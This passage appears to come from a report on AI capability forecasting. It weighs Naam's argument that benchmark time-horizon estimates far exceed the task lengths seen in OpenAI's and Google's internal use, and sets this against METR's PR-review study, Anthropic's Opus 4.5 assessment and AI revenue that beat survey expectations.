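Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that even an accurate benchmark forecast can mislead people about real work. Naam compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on METR's scale with data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. An estimate based on general benchmark scores puts this length at 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal figures about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam argues that automatic marking favours clear-cut tasks, while real research is messy.

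A factor above 100 probably overstates the difference. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index rather than measured directly by METR, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in other ways besides being messier. Naam also discusses the criticism that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete nearly 90% of the others to reach 80% overall, which could drastically shorten its measured horizon.

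Other evidence supports a more limited version of the objection. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers of software projects in the benchmark reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. Their projects cover 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Anthropic found a similar gap when it assessed Opus 4.5. The company could easily rule out a dangerous level of research ability for models below certain benchmark scores. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores, but none of 18 employees who used it heavily thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

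Not all real-world measures lag behind the benchmarks, however. The median survey respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the systems useful well before the systems could replace a researcher. A forecast that SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% in spring 2026 was right about the score, but someone planning for the automation of software work would have needed a separate forecast of that automation, and would have had to check that forecast's own track record.
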